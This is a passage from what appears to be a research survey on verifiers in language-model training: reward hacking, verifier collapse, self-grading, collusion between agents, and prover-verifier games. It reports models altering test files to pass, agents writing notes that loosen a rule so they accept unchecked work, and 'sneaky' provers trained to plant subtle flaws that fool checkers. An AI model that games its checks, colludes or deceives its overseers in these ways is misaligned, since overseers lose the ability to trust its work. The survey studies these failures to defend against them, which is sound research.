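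That rule has a drawback for supervision, because a verifier that always receives at least one correct program isn't trained to reject both, as it should when the reasoner can't solve the problem. Both safeguards also need test cases to establish which programs are correct.

Without an answer key, nothing outside the pair contradicts the verifier, and it can end up accepting or rejecting nearly everything. *Sci-CoE* (2026) argues that a verifier rewarded whenever solutions pass its checks can do well by writing trivial ones, such as a formatting check that every solution passes. *CoVerRL* (2026) treats the most common answer as correct, and reports that the verifier in an earlier method of this kind came to reject nearly everything. Solutions that reached the common answer resembled one another, while the others varied widely, so the verifier learned from a much narrower range of solutions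 to accept than to reject. Training on equal numbers of both kinds, with a different algorithm, kept the verifier stable. TANGO's verifier also collapsed toward rejection, even with an answer key.

Overall accuracy can hide these collapses when most solutions are correct or most are incorrect. Reporting two separate rates, the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of incorrect solutions rejected, reveals them.

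### A model that grades itself

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) turns each request into a checklist and rewards a response for the share of items that the verifier marks as met. When the model in training marked its own responses without constraints, its score on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Dash and colleagues call this failure always-yes collapse, because the verifier comes to approve almost every item.

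They give two reasons for it. First, a model is most likely to overrate the responses it finds easiest to write. Second, when the same weights both write and grade the responses, an update can raise the reward by improving the responses or by making the grading more lenient, and the reward alone can't be used to tell which happened.

Their remedies address both causes. The model also trains as a verifier on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses. It labels those responses by repeated votes and discards the uncertain ones. Taking several votes per item makes the reward less noisy. A penalty discourages "yes" votes on responses that failed at least one item.

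| Version | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.89% |
| Labelled examples, three votes per item, strong penalty | 74.77% |
| Labelled examples, three votes, weaker penalty | 75.56% |
| Recent responses added, three votes | 76.27% |
| Recent responses added, eight votes | 77.02% |

With 541 prompts, the standard error of each figure is nearly two points, so the differences between rows could be due to chance. The runs also lasted only 100 steps, so they show that the remedies allow some improvement, but not that the remedies would still work after 400.

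Separate verifiers did much better. With a fixed 20-billion-parameter model as the verifier, the IFEval score reached 84.2% after 500 steps, and with a 120-billion-parameter one it reached 85.0%. In a test on the starting model's responses, the smaller verifier wrongly approved about 28% of the unmet requirements.

The most informative comparison used a frozen copy of the starting model as the verifier. After 200 steps the score was 73.83%, almost unchanged from the start. The copy's judgements were too poor to improve the score, but they did not cause a collapse. This suggests that the damage in the self-grading run came from the grader changing along with the writer during training, though the two runs differed in length.

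### Collusion, cycling and forgetting

Two separate agents can also become more lenient towards each other, even when their weights don't change. In *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), two agents play a game over ten rounds in which each completes a task and then accepts or rejects the other's work. An agent may accept only after receiving the other's complete work log. A limit on message length prevents the complete log from getting through, so the agents should always reject.

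Afterwards, each agent learns whether its verdict matched the quality of the work. Since the work is right 87% of the time, an agent that follows the rule usually learns that it was wrong to reject. Agents wrote themselves notes that loosened the rule, and then began to accept the work. With Qwen3.6-27B, both agents accepted unchecked work in 65.0% of rounds.

The same incentive applies to any verifier that earns reward for agreeing with an answer key. If the verifier can't tell whether a piece of work is right, it earns more by approving as soon as the reasoner is right more than half the time. An extra penalty for false acceptance helps only if it is large enough. With +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, Luo and colleagues show that blind approval still pays unless the extra penalty exceeds

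(4p − 2) / (1 − p)

where p is the share of work that is right. At p = 0.87 the penalty has to be more than about 11, and at p = 0.95 more than 36. Blind approval therefore becomes harder to deter as the reasoner improves.

Luo and colleagues instead made the reward depend on whether the agent has evidence. An agent with the log gets +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. An agent without the log gets 0 for rejecting and −1 for accepting, even if the work was right. After training with this reward, the rate of mutual unchecked acceptance fell to 1.0% on new tasks, and the agents still accepted work when they had the log. However, the program that determines whether an agent has evidence checks only that the log arrived. An agent that received every log and approved without reading it would still average 0.87 − 0.13 = +0.74, because approval would be the right verdict 87% of the time.

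Another hazard of training two models against each other is cycling, in which each keeps adjusting to the other's latest change. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) train a discriminator to tell human work from the model's, and multiply its score by a correctness check. When the discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely during training. Giving it summaries of plot, style and tone instead made training steadier. Large swings in a superficial feature therefore suggest that the two models are cycling over that feature.

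Damani and colleagues also provide the clearest case of joint training reversing a hack. Their model had to write programs that solved arithmetic puzzles, but it could get the same reward by altering the file that tested them. Cheating appeared around step 30 but soon fell to almost nothing, ending at about 1%. They suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as the model's work. Cheating stayed above 96% in runs that had no discriminator and only penalised the model for drifting from its starting point.

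This depended on good demonstrations to imitate. Another model had written them, and about 90% were honest. If most of them had cheated, training would have done little to make the discriminator score cheating lower. How the rewards were combined also mattered. When Damani and colleagues added the two scores instead of multiplying them, a cheating program could still get the reward for passing its altered test. The Generative Adversarial Reasoner also adds its rewards.

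A verifier that trains only on the reasoner's latest work may also forget how to catch older mistakes. To prevent this, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, mix past answers from a replay buffer into the critic's training. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 41.3% with the full system and 35.4% without the buffer. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses replay buffers, and updates the discriminator several times for each update of the reasoner so that it doesn't fall behind. Researchers can test for forgetting directly by saving some of the reasoner's early mistakes and giving them to the verifier again later.

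Cai and colleagues encountered a different problem as the reasoner's answers approached the experts' in quality. A critic that saw one answer at a time could only guess, and its random verdicts destabilised training. They therefore had the critic compare the reasoner's answer with an expert's and allowed it to declare a tie. This fix requires an expert answer to every question.

### How much a stronger verifier helps

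In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. A fixed verifier marked each answer against a list of criteria, and they compared its marks with those of a panel of three stronger models from different companies. The weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects.

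The measure of hacking was the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. Newly credited criteria were those the verifier had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier.

| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

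The stronger verifier stopped the growth, but about a fifth of the new credits it gave were still wrong. The first row also shows that a verifier's agreement rate before training is a poor guide to its accuracy during training. A verifier that had agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria gave most of its new credits in error, because training steers the model towards whatever the verifier gets wrong.

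Results on HealthBench, a separate medical test, followed the same pattern. The model trained with the weak verifier did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and their panel may make some of the same mistakes as the verifiers.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the kinds of error were nearly the same. In 36% of cases, the answer met only some parts of a criterion that had several. In 35%, the verifier credited the answer with something it didn't say. In the other 29%, the verifier accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim.

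Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the model write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the criteria. This difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weak verifier, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the verifier's own scores kept rising almost to the end.

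A better verifier can't repair bad criteria. In the medical run with the strong verifier, panel members who had the criteria preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without the criteria, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much wordier. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Ma and colleagues' fact lists for search reports have the same bias.

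### Auditing a verifier before training

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested their verifiers before training anything. They generated explanations with known true scores, including faithful, partial and padded ones, and had each verifier score them. They then calculated the selection error, which is how often the verifier scores the worse output higher across all pairs with different true scores. They also calculated the signed gap, which is the average of the verifier's score minus the true score. The gap is positive for an optimistic verifier and negative for a pessimistic one.

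Suppose the article on the 1961 film and Varden's biography together establish that the answer to the film question is Turin. Four explanations cite different documents. The true score is F1 over the cited documents, but the verifier measures only recall, the share of the two necessary documents that the explanation cites. The last two columns give the GRPO advantages.

| Explanation cites | True score | Verifier's score | Advantage from true score | Advantage from verifier |
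|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Both documents | 1.00 | 1.00 | +1.27 | +0.90 |
| B. Both, plus four irrelevant ones | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.12 | +0.90 |
| C. The biography only | 0.67 | 0.50 | +0.35 | −0.30 |
| D. The article on the remake only | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.50 | −1.51 |

The verifier ranks four of the six pairs correctly, ties A with B, and wrongly prefers B to C. If the tie counts as half an error, its selection error is (0.5 + 1) / 6 = 0.25. The signed gap is (0 + 0.50 − 0.17 + 0) / 4 = +0.08, so its scores are slightly too high on average. Training would encourage the padded explanation B as strongly as A, and discourage C, which it should encourage.

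A verifier that gave every explanation half its true score would have a larger gap, −0.27, but a selection error of zero. It would do no harm in GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the halving and give the correct advantages.

The next table gives Arunkumar and colleagues' measurements. The true score was 0.731 before training. Two figures in the last column are from two runs.

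| What the verifier does | Selection error | Direction of error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the true score | 0 | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | Optimistic | 0.714 |
| Rewards sufficient facts, ignores padding | 0.208 | Optimistic | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Measures recall only | 0.132 | Optimistic | 0.692 |
| Confuses a few similar facts | 0.030 | Optimistic | 0.844, 0.806 |
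| Misreads 5% of citations at random | 0.043 | Pessimistic | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% at random | 0.143 | Pessimistic | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% at random | 0.308 | Pessimistic | 0.641 |
| Works from rules with one missing | 0.02–0.04 | Pessimistic | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Has a language model read the citations | 0.090 | Pessimistic | 0.865 |

Selection error alone does not predict the damage. The verifier that checked only the decision had the worst selection error, but it provided no signal in most training steps. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore also count the share of steps in which the scores varied enough to produce an update. They define damage as the true score lost relative to training on the exact reward, and find that

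damage ≈ b × selection error × share of steps with an update

where b is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. In the first run with the verifier that ignored padding, 82 of the 150 steps produced an update, so the formula gives 1.81 × 0.208 × 0.55 = 0.21. The actual damage was 0.871 − 0.667 = 0.20. With 30% random misreading, every step produced an update, and the formula gives 0.77 × 0.308 × 1 = 0.24, against an actual 0.23.

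Those two verifiers did about equal damage in total, but the random one needed a selection error 1.5 times as large and nearly twice as many updates to do it. Arunkumar and colleagues explain that an optimistic verifier rewards something the model can learn to do, which is to add more facts, and this always works. A verifier that misreads at random favours a different explanation each time, which mostly wastes training.

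The data can't fully separate the effect of optimism from that of consistency, because all the optimistic verifiers erred consistently and the only pessimistic ones with large selection errors erred randomly. A verifier that consistently underrated one kind of good explanation might do more harm than the formula predicts. Consistency was also what mattered in *Wrong the Same Way*.

The language-model judge did no measurable harm because it ranked explanations nearly correctly, and its errors tended to underrate them. It also only had to identify which facts an explanation cited, and a program that encoded the rules exactly computed the score from its output. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini had to judge the content of medical answers, and it did a lot of harm. The safe result comes from one run with one judge, so it is better evidence for auditing a judge before use than for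 trusting judges in general.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, two base models and several other changes. The verifier that ignored padding overrated explanations in every configuration, by 0.14 to 0.31. It lowered the true score in all ten new runs, clearly in seven. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage for a given selection error. The damage was smaller than in the original runs, ranging from 0.02 to 0.10 compared with an average of 0.22. Changes to the number of trained parameters, numerical precision and the amount of training did not explain the difference. But when the researchers gave a better starting point to a model that had shown almost no damage, the damage rose to 0.09, which suggests that a model must reach a certain level of skill before it can exploit the verifier.

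The audit therefore predicts the kind of failure but not its severity. It also needs outputs with known true scores, which were available without extra work in this setting but would require expert labour in most others.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya and colleagues derive the point at which a fixed verifier's errors turn training harmful. Let p be the share of answers the verifier accepts, which is also the average reward, and let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They assume that the verifier never rejects a right answer, so the share of right answers is p(1 − q). Training raises p, but correctness falls whenever

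p × (rise in q) > (1 − q) × (rise in p)

Suppose the verifier accepts a share p = 60% of answers and a share q = 30% of those are wrong, so 42% of all answers are both accepted and right. An update then raises p by 2 percentage points and q by 3. The higher error rate lowers the share of accepted, right answers by about 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018, while the higher acceptance rate raises it by 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014. Reward therefore rises by 2 percentage points while the share of accepted, right answers falls by about 0.4.

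Moya and colleagues trace growth in q to two effects. The first is that accepted errors influence each update in proportion to how common they already are, so hacking reinforces itself. The second, which they call leakage, occurs when the changes that favor right answers over rejected ones favor accepted errors even more. In the film example, learning to quote a source might favor good attempts over rejected ones, but favor the well-sourced wrong answer "Leeds" the most. Leakage can also shrink q.

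The outcome of training therefore depends on how many accepted answers are wrong at the start. In a simulation, correctness rose throughout training when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at first. It rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell from the start when 50% were wrong. A developer who watched only the first part of the 30% run would have concluded that the verifier was good enough.

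Their remedy uses audits, which are checks by someone or something that knows the right answer. An audit finds some accepted answers that are wrong, and the obvious correction is to make those answers less likely. However, this can also suppress right answers that resemble them. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. If g is the direction of the ordinary update and h is the direction that most increases accepted errors, the correction is

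−λ × (h − the part of h that lies along g)

where λ sets its strength. With the acceptance rate unaffected, any probability that the correction takes away from accepted errors has to go to right answers.

The proof assumes that the audits cover every error the model makes, that the correction is strong enough, and that the verifier never rejects right answers. In the digit-replacement experiment, however, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers brought correctness to only two points below the 97.2% reached by auditing all of them. Partial audits probably worked well because the errors were so alike that a quarter of them were representative of the rest. Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that errors fall into a few stable types gives some hope that partial audits would work on other tasks, but auditing a quarter of all accepted answers would require a lot of expert labelling.

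The warning sign that Mahmoud and colleagues found uses only the model's own probabilities and the criteria, and it worked in all four of their main runs. This is compatible with Moya and colleagues' proof that the training record can't reveal accepted errors. The proof shows that no monitor of this kind can work for every possible pattern of errors, but one can still work for the patterns that occur in practice. The warning sign is worth watching, but it can't replace labels.

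### From fixed verifiers to jointly trained ones

The exact measurements of reward hacking, the rubric study and the theory all concern fixed verifiers. The evidence on jointly trained verifiers is mostly reports of collapses and the changes that prevented them, with results usually measured by the reasoner's accuracy.

Joint training helps a verifier keep up with the reasoner. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a frozen verifier's error rate rose as the reasoner improved, while a jointly trained verifier's fell. But joint training adds failures that a fixed verifier can't have, including empty solutions, growing leniency and forgetting.

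Selection error and the signed gap apply to any verifier, but an audit before training is less informative if the verifier will change, so it has to be repeated on the reasoner's current work. Good scores on held-out pairs can also be misleading. In *TraceForge* (2026), the critic, which had to tell real reasoning from generated reasoning, was at first smaller than the generator. Within a few hundred steps, it had learned shortcuts that scored well on held-out pairs but taught the generator nothing. Liu and colleagues trained their reasoner successfully with a smaller discriminator, but they also used an answer key and labels from a stronger model.

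Moya and colleagues' proof applies only partly here, because it assumes that the training record contains no information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts. An answer key breaks that assumption, and a developer who has one can count false acceptances as training proceeds. In systems without a key, such as *CoVerRL*, updating the verifier adds no outside information, so the same argument should apply.

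A developer without an answer key needs some labels from outside the training loop. If an audit of 300 randomly chosen accepted answers finds no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate among accepted answers is below 1%. That figure applies only to the audited versions of the verifier and reasoner, and the next round of joint training changes both.

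## Training an adversary against the verifier: prover-verifier games

ARR, TANGO and the Generative Adversarial Reasoner train their verifiers on mistakes that the reasoner makes while learning to answer correctly. A prover-verifier game adds a model that earns reward for wrong answers the verifier accepts. Developers then train the verifier to reject those answers. On the film question, the added model might quote Colm's biography accurately, omit the film's year, and answer "Leeds".

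### From interactive proofs to a trained game

Prover-verifier games are based on interactive proofs, which computer scientists introduced in 1985. In an interactive proof, a trusted verifier with limited computing power questions a powerful but untrusted prover. The method is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one.

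*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser who checks a conference schedule for conflicts by picking one of its J requirements at random. A schedule with a conflict fails the check with probability at least 1/J, whatever anyone says in its defence. A neural network trained as a verifier has no such guarantee, so attacking it may be the only way to learn how sound it is.

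*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned the interactive proof into a training method. The verifier earns reward for correctly answering a yes-or-no question, and the prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers "yes". The two therefore cooperate when the true answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no". Anil and colleagues worked out how the game's equilibria depend on which player commits to a strategy first.

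| Order of play | Where the game can settle |
|---|---|
| Verifier commits before seeing the question or the prover's strategy | Only on complete and sound methods of proof |
| Both commit at once, before the question | On such methods, but also on a verifier that ignores the prover |
| Prover commits, then the verifier, then the question arrives | On a prover whose messages carry no information |
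| Verifier sees the question before committing | On a rule that fits that one question and needs no proof |

The verifier should go first because it then has to choose a rule that holds up against whatever the prover does next.

The experiments were tiny. In one, the verifier had to classify a 10×10 image by the colour of a plus sign but could look at only part of the image, and the prover sent it coordinates. Afterwards, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and either kept training the prover or optimised its messages directly. The verifier from the game still rejected at least 99% of false cases, while one trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none. (The paper's tables label these figures precision, but precision can't be zero for a verifier that accepts every true case. The text also calls them specificity, which fits.)

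### Helpful and sneaky provers

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., July 2024) applied the game to language models. The OpenAI team used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school math problems with known answers. A single prover plays one of two roles, depending on its prompt. It earns reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. The sneaky prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer.

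Let h(x) be the helpful prover's solution to problem x, and let v be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. Kirchner and colleagues define the goal as follows:

completeness: for every x, h(x) is correct and v(x, h(x)) = 1

soundness: for every prover p of the same model family and every x, if p(x) is incorrect then v(x, p(x)) = 0

A solution counts as correct if its final answer is right, so the sneaky prover gets no reward for writing faulty solutions that reach the right answer by luck, and the verifier learns to accept them.

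In the game their theorem covers, the verifier commits first and minimises its classification error on an equal mix of helpful and sneaky solutions. The prover must earn more for any solution that fits its assigned role than for any that does not, and among solutions that fit, it must earn more for a higher verifier score. The theorem states that the game is in equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness hold.

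Most of the proof is short. At equilibrium, the verifier makes no errors on the solutions it receives. It also gives no unused wrong solution a score above 0, because otherwise the sneaky prover could earn more by switching to that solution, which equilibrium rules out. Conversely, if the verifier is complete and sound, neither player can gain by changing strategy.

This argument requires a sneaky prover that can find any wrong solution, so the theorem assumes that the provers include every deterministic mapping from problems to solutions. Real language models are a small subset of these mappings. As a result, a verifier can appear sound just because the sneaky prover never found a solution that would have fooled it. The proof also assumes that the verifier can reach zero error, which a deliberately small model may not be able to do. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge the gap between theory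 and practice, and say they have no guarantee of finding an equilibrium efficiently.

### Starting again each round

In each round, Kirchner and colleagues first train the verifier to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones. They then freeze it and train the prover against it with reinforcement learning, on a separate half of the problems. This roughly follows the order of play in the theorem, where the verifier commits first and the prover responds.

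At the start of the next round, both models return to their original weights. Only the verifier's training data changes between rounds. It combines solutions from the initial prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The total amount of data stays the same, so new attacks replace some older examples.

TANGO and the Generative Adversarial Reasoner instead keep updating the same verifier. Restarting the verifier takes more compute per round, but makes it less likely to forget old attacks, because they are still in the data when it learns new ones. Restarting also produces a series of fixed verifiers that an assessor can attack and compare. However, each verifier becomes outdated during its round as the provers keep training. Kirchner and colleagues rely on this, because the point at which the sneaky prover starts to fool the verifier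 shows how strong the verifier was.

### Rewarding deception in the right order

The reward that worked best breaks one of the theorem's conditions. It prioritizes convincing the verifier, while an alternative that follows the theorem more closely prioritizes the assigned role. Here are both rewards for four invented attempts at the film question by a sneaky prover. The verifier's scores average zero within the group.

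| Attempt | Verifier's score | Reward, convincing first | Reward, role first |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Leeds", quotes Colm's biography | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| "Turin", quotes Varden's biography | +0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| "Leeds", no source | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| "Turin", no source | −1.5 | −1 | −2 |

The convincing-first reward gives −1 to every attempt with a below-average score, so an unconvincing wrong answer earns less than a convincing right one. The role-first reward instead gives any wrong answer more than any right one. When trained with it, the sneaky prover quickly learned to give wrong answers but only slowly learned to make them convincing, and later verifiers were not consistently harder to fool.

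Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the role-first reward made the helpful and sneaky solutions look different too early. Since nearly all the sneaky solutions are wrong, a verifier can then score well by recognising their style, without checking any mathematics. To test this, they trained a very small model to tell the two kinds apart. With the convincing-first reward, the small model separated them almost perfectly by the end of the first round but was close to guessing throughout the last round. With the role-first reward, the two kinds stayed easy to separate. This fits the explanation well, although they had not tuned the role-first version thoroughly.

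The same problem can arise in any game that assigns one model to give wrong answers. A verifier's accuracy on sneaky solutions is weak evidence that it can detect errors if those solutions also have a recognisable style, so an assessor should run the same kind of test with a small model.

### How hard the verifiers were to fool

During joint training, the helpful and sneaky provers share weights, which might hinder the sneaky one. To avoid this, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers against each finished verifier, using the two rewards in the table and a third based only on the verifier's score. For the first two rewards, they counted an attack as successful when 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones. For the third, they counted it as successful when the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%.

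Attacks generally needed more training steps to beat verifiers from later rounds. After round 0, none of the three attacks beat a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute within the limit of 8,000 steps. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute remained vulnerable to two of the three until round 4.

The size of the verifier relative to the prover mattered at both extremes.

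| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | What happened |
|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | Training became unstable, and the prover was weak and hard to read |
| One thousandth to about one sixtieth | The sneaky prover needed longer in later rounds, and the helpful prover improved |
| Equal | The verifier did not become more robust, and the prover was accurate but hard to read |

A verifier that is too small may be unable to check the work. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that an equal-sized one fails because the sneaky prover is so similar that it can easily predict the verifier's mistakes. They also say that poor settings could explain both failures. The middle row is encouraging for a supervisor because a verifier far weaker than the prover became harder to fool. But the problems were easy and had standard solutions, and the verifier had learned from an answer key.

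A simpler scheme trained a single prover, with no sneaky role, on the verifier's score alone until most of the prover's answers were wrong, then added its solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round. This also made verifiers more resistant to provers trained this way, but only sometimes made them more resistant to the two sneaky attacks.

### Whether people could check the answers

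The verifier in these experiments also stands in for a person. Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. They gave contractors 45 seconds per solution and collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, leaving out four who did no better than chance. For each prover and problem, they showed contractors at most one correct and one incorrect solution.

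The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging solutions from later helpful provers. The sample included the helpful prover's honest mistakes, so people got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones rather than just becoming more inclined to agree with it.

On sneaky solutions, people's accuracy fell in later rounds. This result is weaker because it comes from a pilot with 10 people, all of whom judged the rounds in order over a month. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed for that reason. Practice would have raised accuracy over that time, but fatigue, rather than subtler deception, could explain the fall.

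Other evidence also suggests that the deception became subtler. When GPT-4 scored small portions of the sneaky solutions, the worst portion stayed bad while the average improved, as expected if a single flaw sat in otherwise sound work. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, includes a problem in which a father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3. The right answer is 45. In round 1 the sneaky prover multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. In round 3 it made Shawna five times Aliya's age and then did all the arithmetic correctly to reach 75, so a checker who verified only the arithmetic would miss the error.

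### The accuracy cost, and a translator to avoid it

Making answers checkable reduced the gain in accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover for correctness alone. It was more accurate than the helpful prover, but it began solving each problem several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking less optimised ones. OpenAI also reports that the game achieved about half the accuracy gain of training on correctness alone, a difference researchers call a legibility tax.

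Some of this loss in accuracy may come from the experiment's design. The helpful prover's accuracy dropped at the end of each round, possibly because it shared weights with a model that was learning to give wrong answers. It also had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for the reader.

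Kim and Lee tried this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (February 2026). They train a solver for correctness and then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's work so that a small verifier can check it. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's final answer. In its sneaky role, it must argue convincingly for a wrong answer, and it is given the right one so that it can avoid it.

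Kim and Lee also weaken the definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues required the prover always to be correct, but Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the translation if its answer is correct, which allows for a solver that sometimes fails. They prove that the verifier-first game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound. The proof follows the earlier one and needs the same kind of unlimited attacker.

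For the experiments, the solver and translator started from Llama-2-7b-chat and the verifier from Qwen2-1.5B. The test set had 1,024 grade-school problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. The comparison with the ordinary game probably overstates the benefit, because the prover in that game wrote its proof without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee say could be another main cause of its low score. The sneaky translator needed more steps in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier became more robust, but there were only two rounds. Kim and Lee describe the translations as shorter and better structured, but did not test them on people.

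A faithful translator also rewrites the solver's wrong answers, which are 43% of the total here. The reward does little to keep these translations from looking convincing. When the solver is wrong, a translation with an above-average verifier score earns the negative of its normalised score, while one with a below-average score earns −2. With four translations per group, the normalised score can't exceed 1.73, so the more convincing translations still earn more than the less convincing ones. The method therefore relies on the verifier to reject them, and Kim and Lee's main results don't include how often it did.

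Splitting the roles also limits what a supervisor can learn about the solver. The translation has to be faithful only to the solver's final answer, so if the solver reached "Turin" through Colm, a clean translation could still go through Varden. The reader would have good reason to believe the answer but wouldn't see that the solver had confused two films.

### Attacking single steps

Other successors aim the adversary at individual steps, which makes the game more like checking a claim or a query. In *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a sneaky generator rewrites one correct step of a solution and a critic judges the result. To confirm that the rewritten step is wrong, the researchers continue the solution from both versions of the step. The rewritten step enters the game only if continuations from the original reach the right answer at least 75% of the time and continuations from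 the rewrite never do.

After two rounds, the critic's score on ProcessBench rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. ProcessBench uses human-labeled errors from ordinary solutions, so practice on planted errors carried over to natural ones. But the rule for admitting steps excludes any error the model can recover from.

Chen and colleagues also found that training against a weak adversary can make the critic worse. After one round, the sneaky generator fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on data from that contest lowered the critic's score from 76.8% to 72.0%. The final score of 77.7% came from pitting the generator against the older critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time.

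In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) alternate between updating the generator and the verifier. The generator earns +1 for a wrong step that the verifier accepts, 0 for a wrong step that it catches, and −1 for a step that is still correct. The verifier earns +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Half of the steps it trains on come from reference solutions and the other half from current and past generators, to prevent forgetting.

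A program marks steps as wrong by comparing their wording, numbers and order of operations with the reference solution. This avoids human labels and can catch an invalid step that leads to the right answer. In one calculus problem, the solver cancelled a factor that equals zero at the point in question and still got the right result. The trained verifier flagged this step, which a verifier trained on sampled continuations missed.

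Juneja and colleagues used the verifier to guide four solver models on five mathematics benchmarks, and report an average gain of 3.4 points over the best earlier trained verifier. However, averaging the individual scores in their table gives a gain of about 2.3 points. The verifier repeatedly accepted solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions, such as one that used a test for alternating series on a series that does not alternate. The researchers suspect that their generator was not capable enough to invent errors of this kind, which would mean that the adversary's ability to invent errors limits how thorough a verifier trained this way can be.

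Both of these systems started the generator and verifier from models of the same size, a setup that worked badly for Kirchner and colleagues. Juneja and colleagues gained more from enlarging the generator than from enlarging the verifier. The best size ratio therefore seems to depend on the task and the training method, and developers should not treat one sixtieth as a general limit.

### Letting the verifier ask questions

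In most of these games, the prover sends one message and the verifier responds with a verdict. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) let the verifier ask questions over several turns, which in theory allows a limited verifier to check a far larger class of problems. They also show that the match Anil and colleagues found between equilibria and valid proofs does not hold without some restrictive assumptions about the two players.

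The main experiment used GPT-4o as prover and GPT-4o-mini as verifier. The verifier had to decide whether a Python program met its specification, and half of the programs contained a planted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, questioning one or two provers improved the verifier's accuracy by around 11% compared with training it alone.

Soundness concerns the worst case, so Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test program ten times and counted the programs that the verifier got wrong every time. An attacker could reliably exploit these cases. The scheme in which the verifier questioned two provers that could not communicate did best on this measure, and most other schemes also beat the verifier trained alone.

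Some of their verifiers drifted towards rejecting too much, as TANGO's did. The training kept only examples that the verifier had predicted correctly, which reinforced its early tendency to reject. Replacing some of its predictions with the true label largely prevented this and improved the worst-case results of every scheme.

### What the attacks measure, and what they need

Prover-verifier games provide a measure of how much effort it takes to fool a verifier. ARR, TANGO and the Generative Adversarial Reasoner report no comparable figure, but a developer could obtain one for any of them by freezing the verifier and training a sneaky model against it. The figure applies only to the attack that produced it. For example, "no exploit in 8,000 steps" covers one search method, run from one starting model. Kirchner and colleagues did not try attacks that use the verifier's weights, whereas Anil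 and colleagues used them to optimise messages directly.

Prompting a model to attack a verifier takes fewer resources than training one to do it, but it is a weaker test. In two stress tests, Zhang and colleagues instructed a model to defend wrong answers, and a second model acting as verifier rejected most of the defences. A prover trained against that verifier might still find arguments that it accepts.

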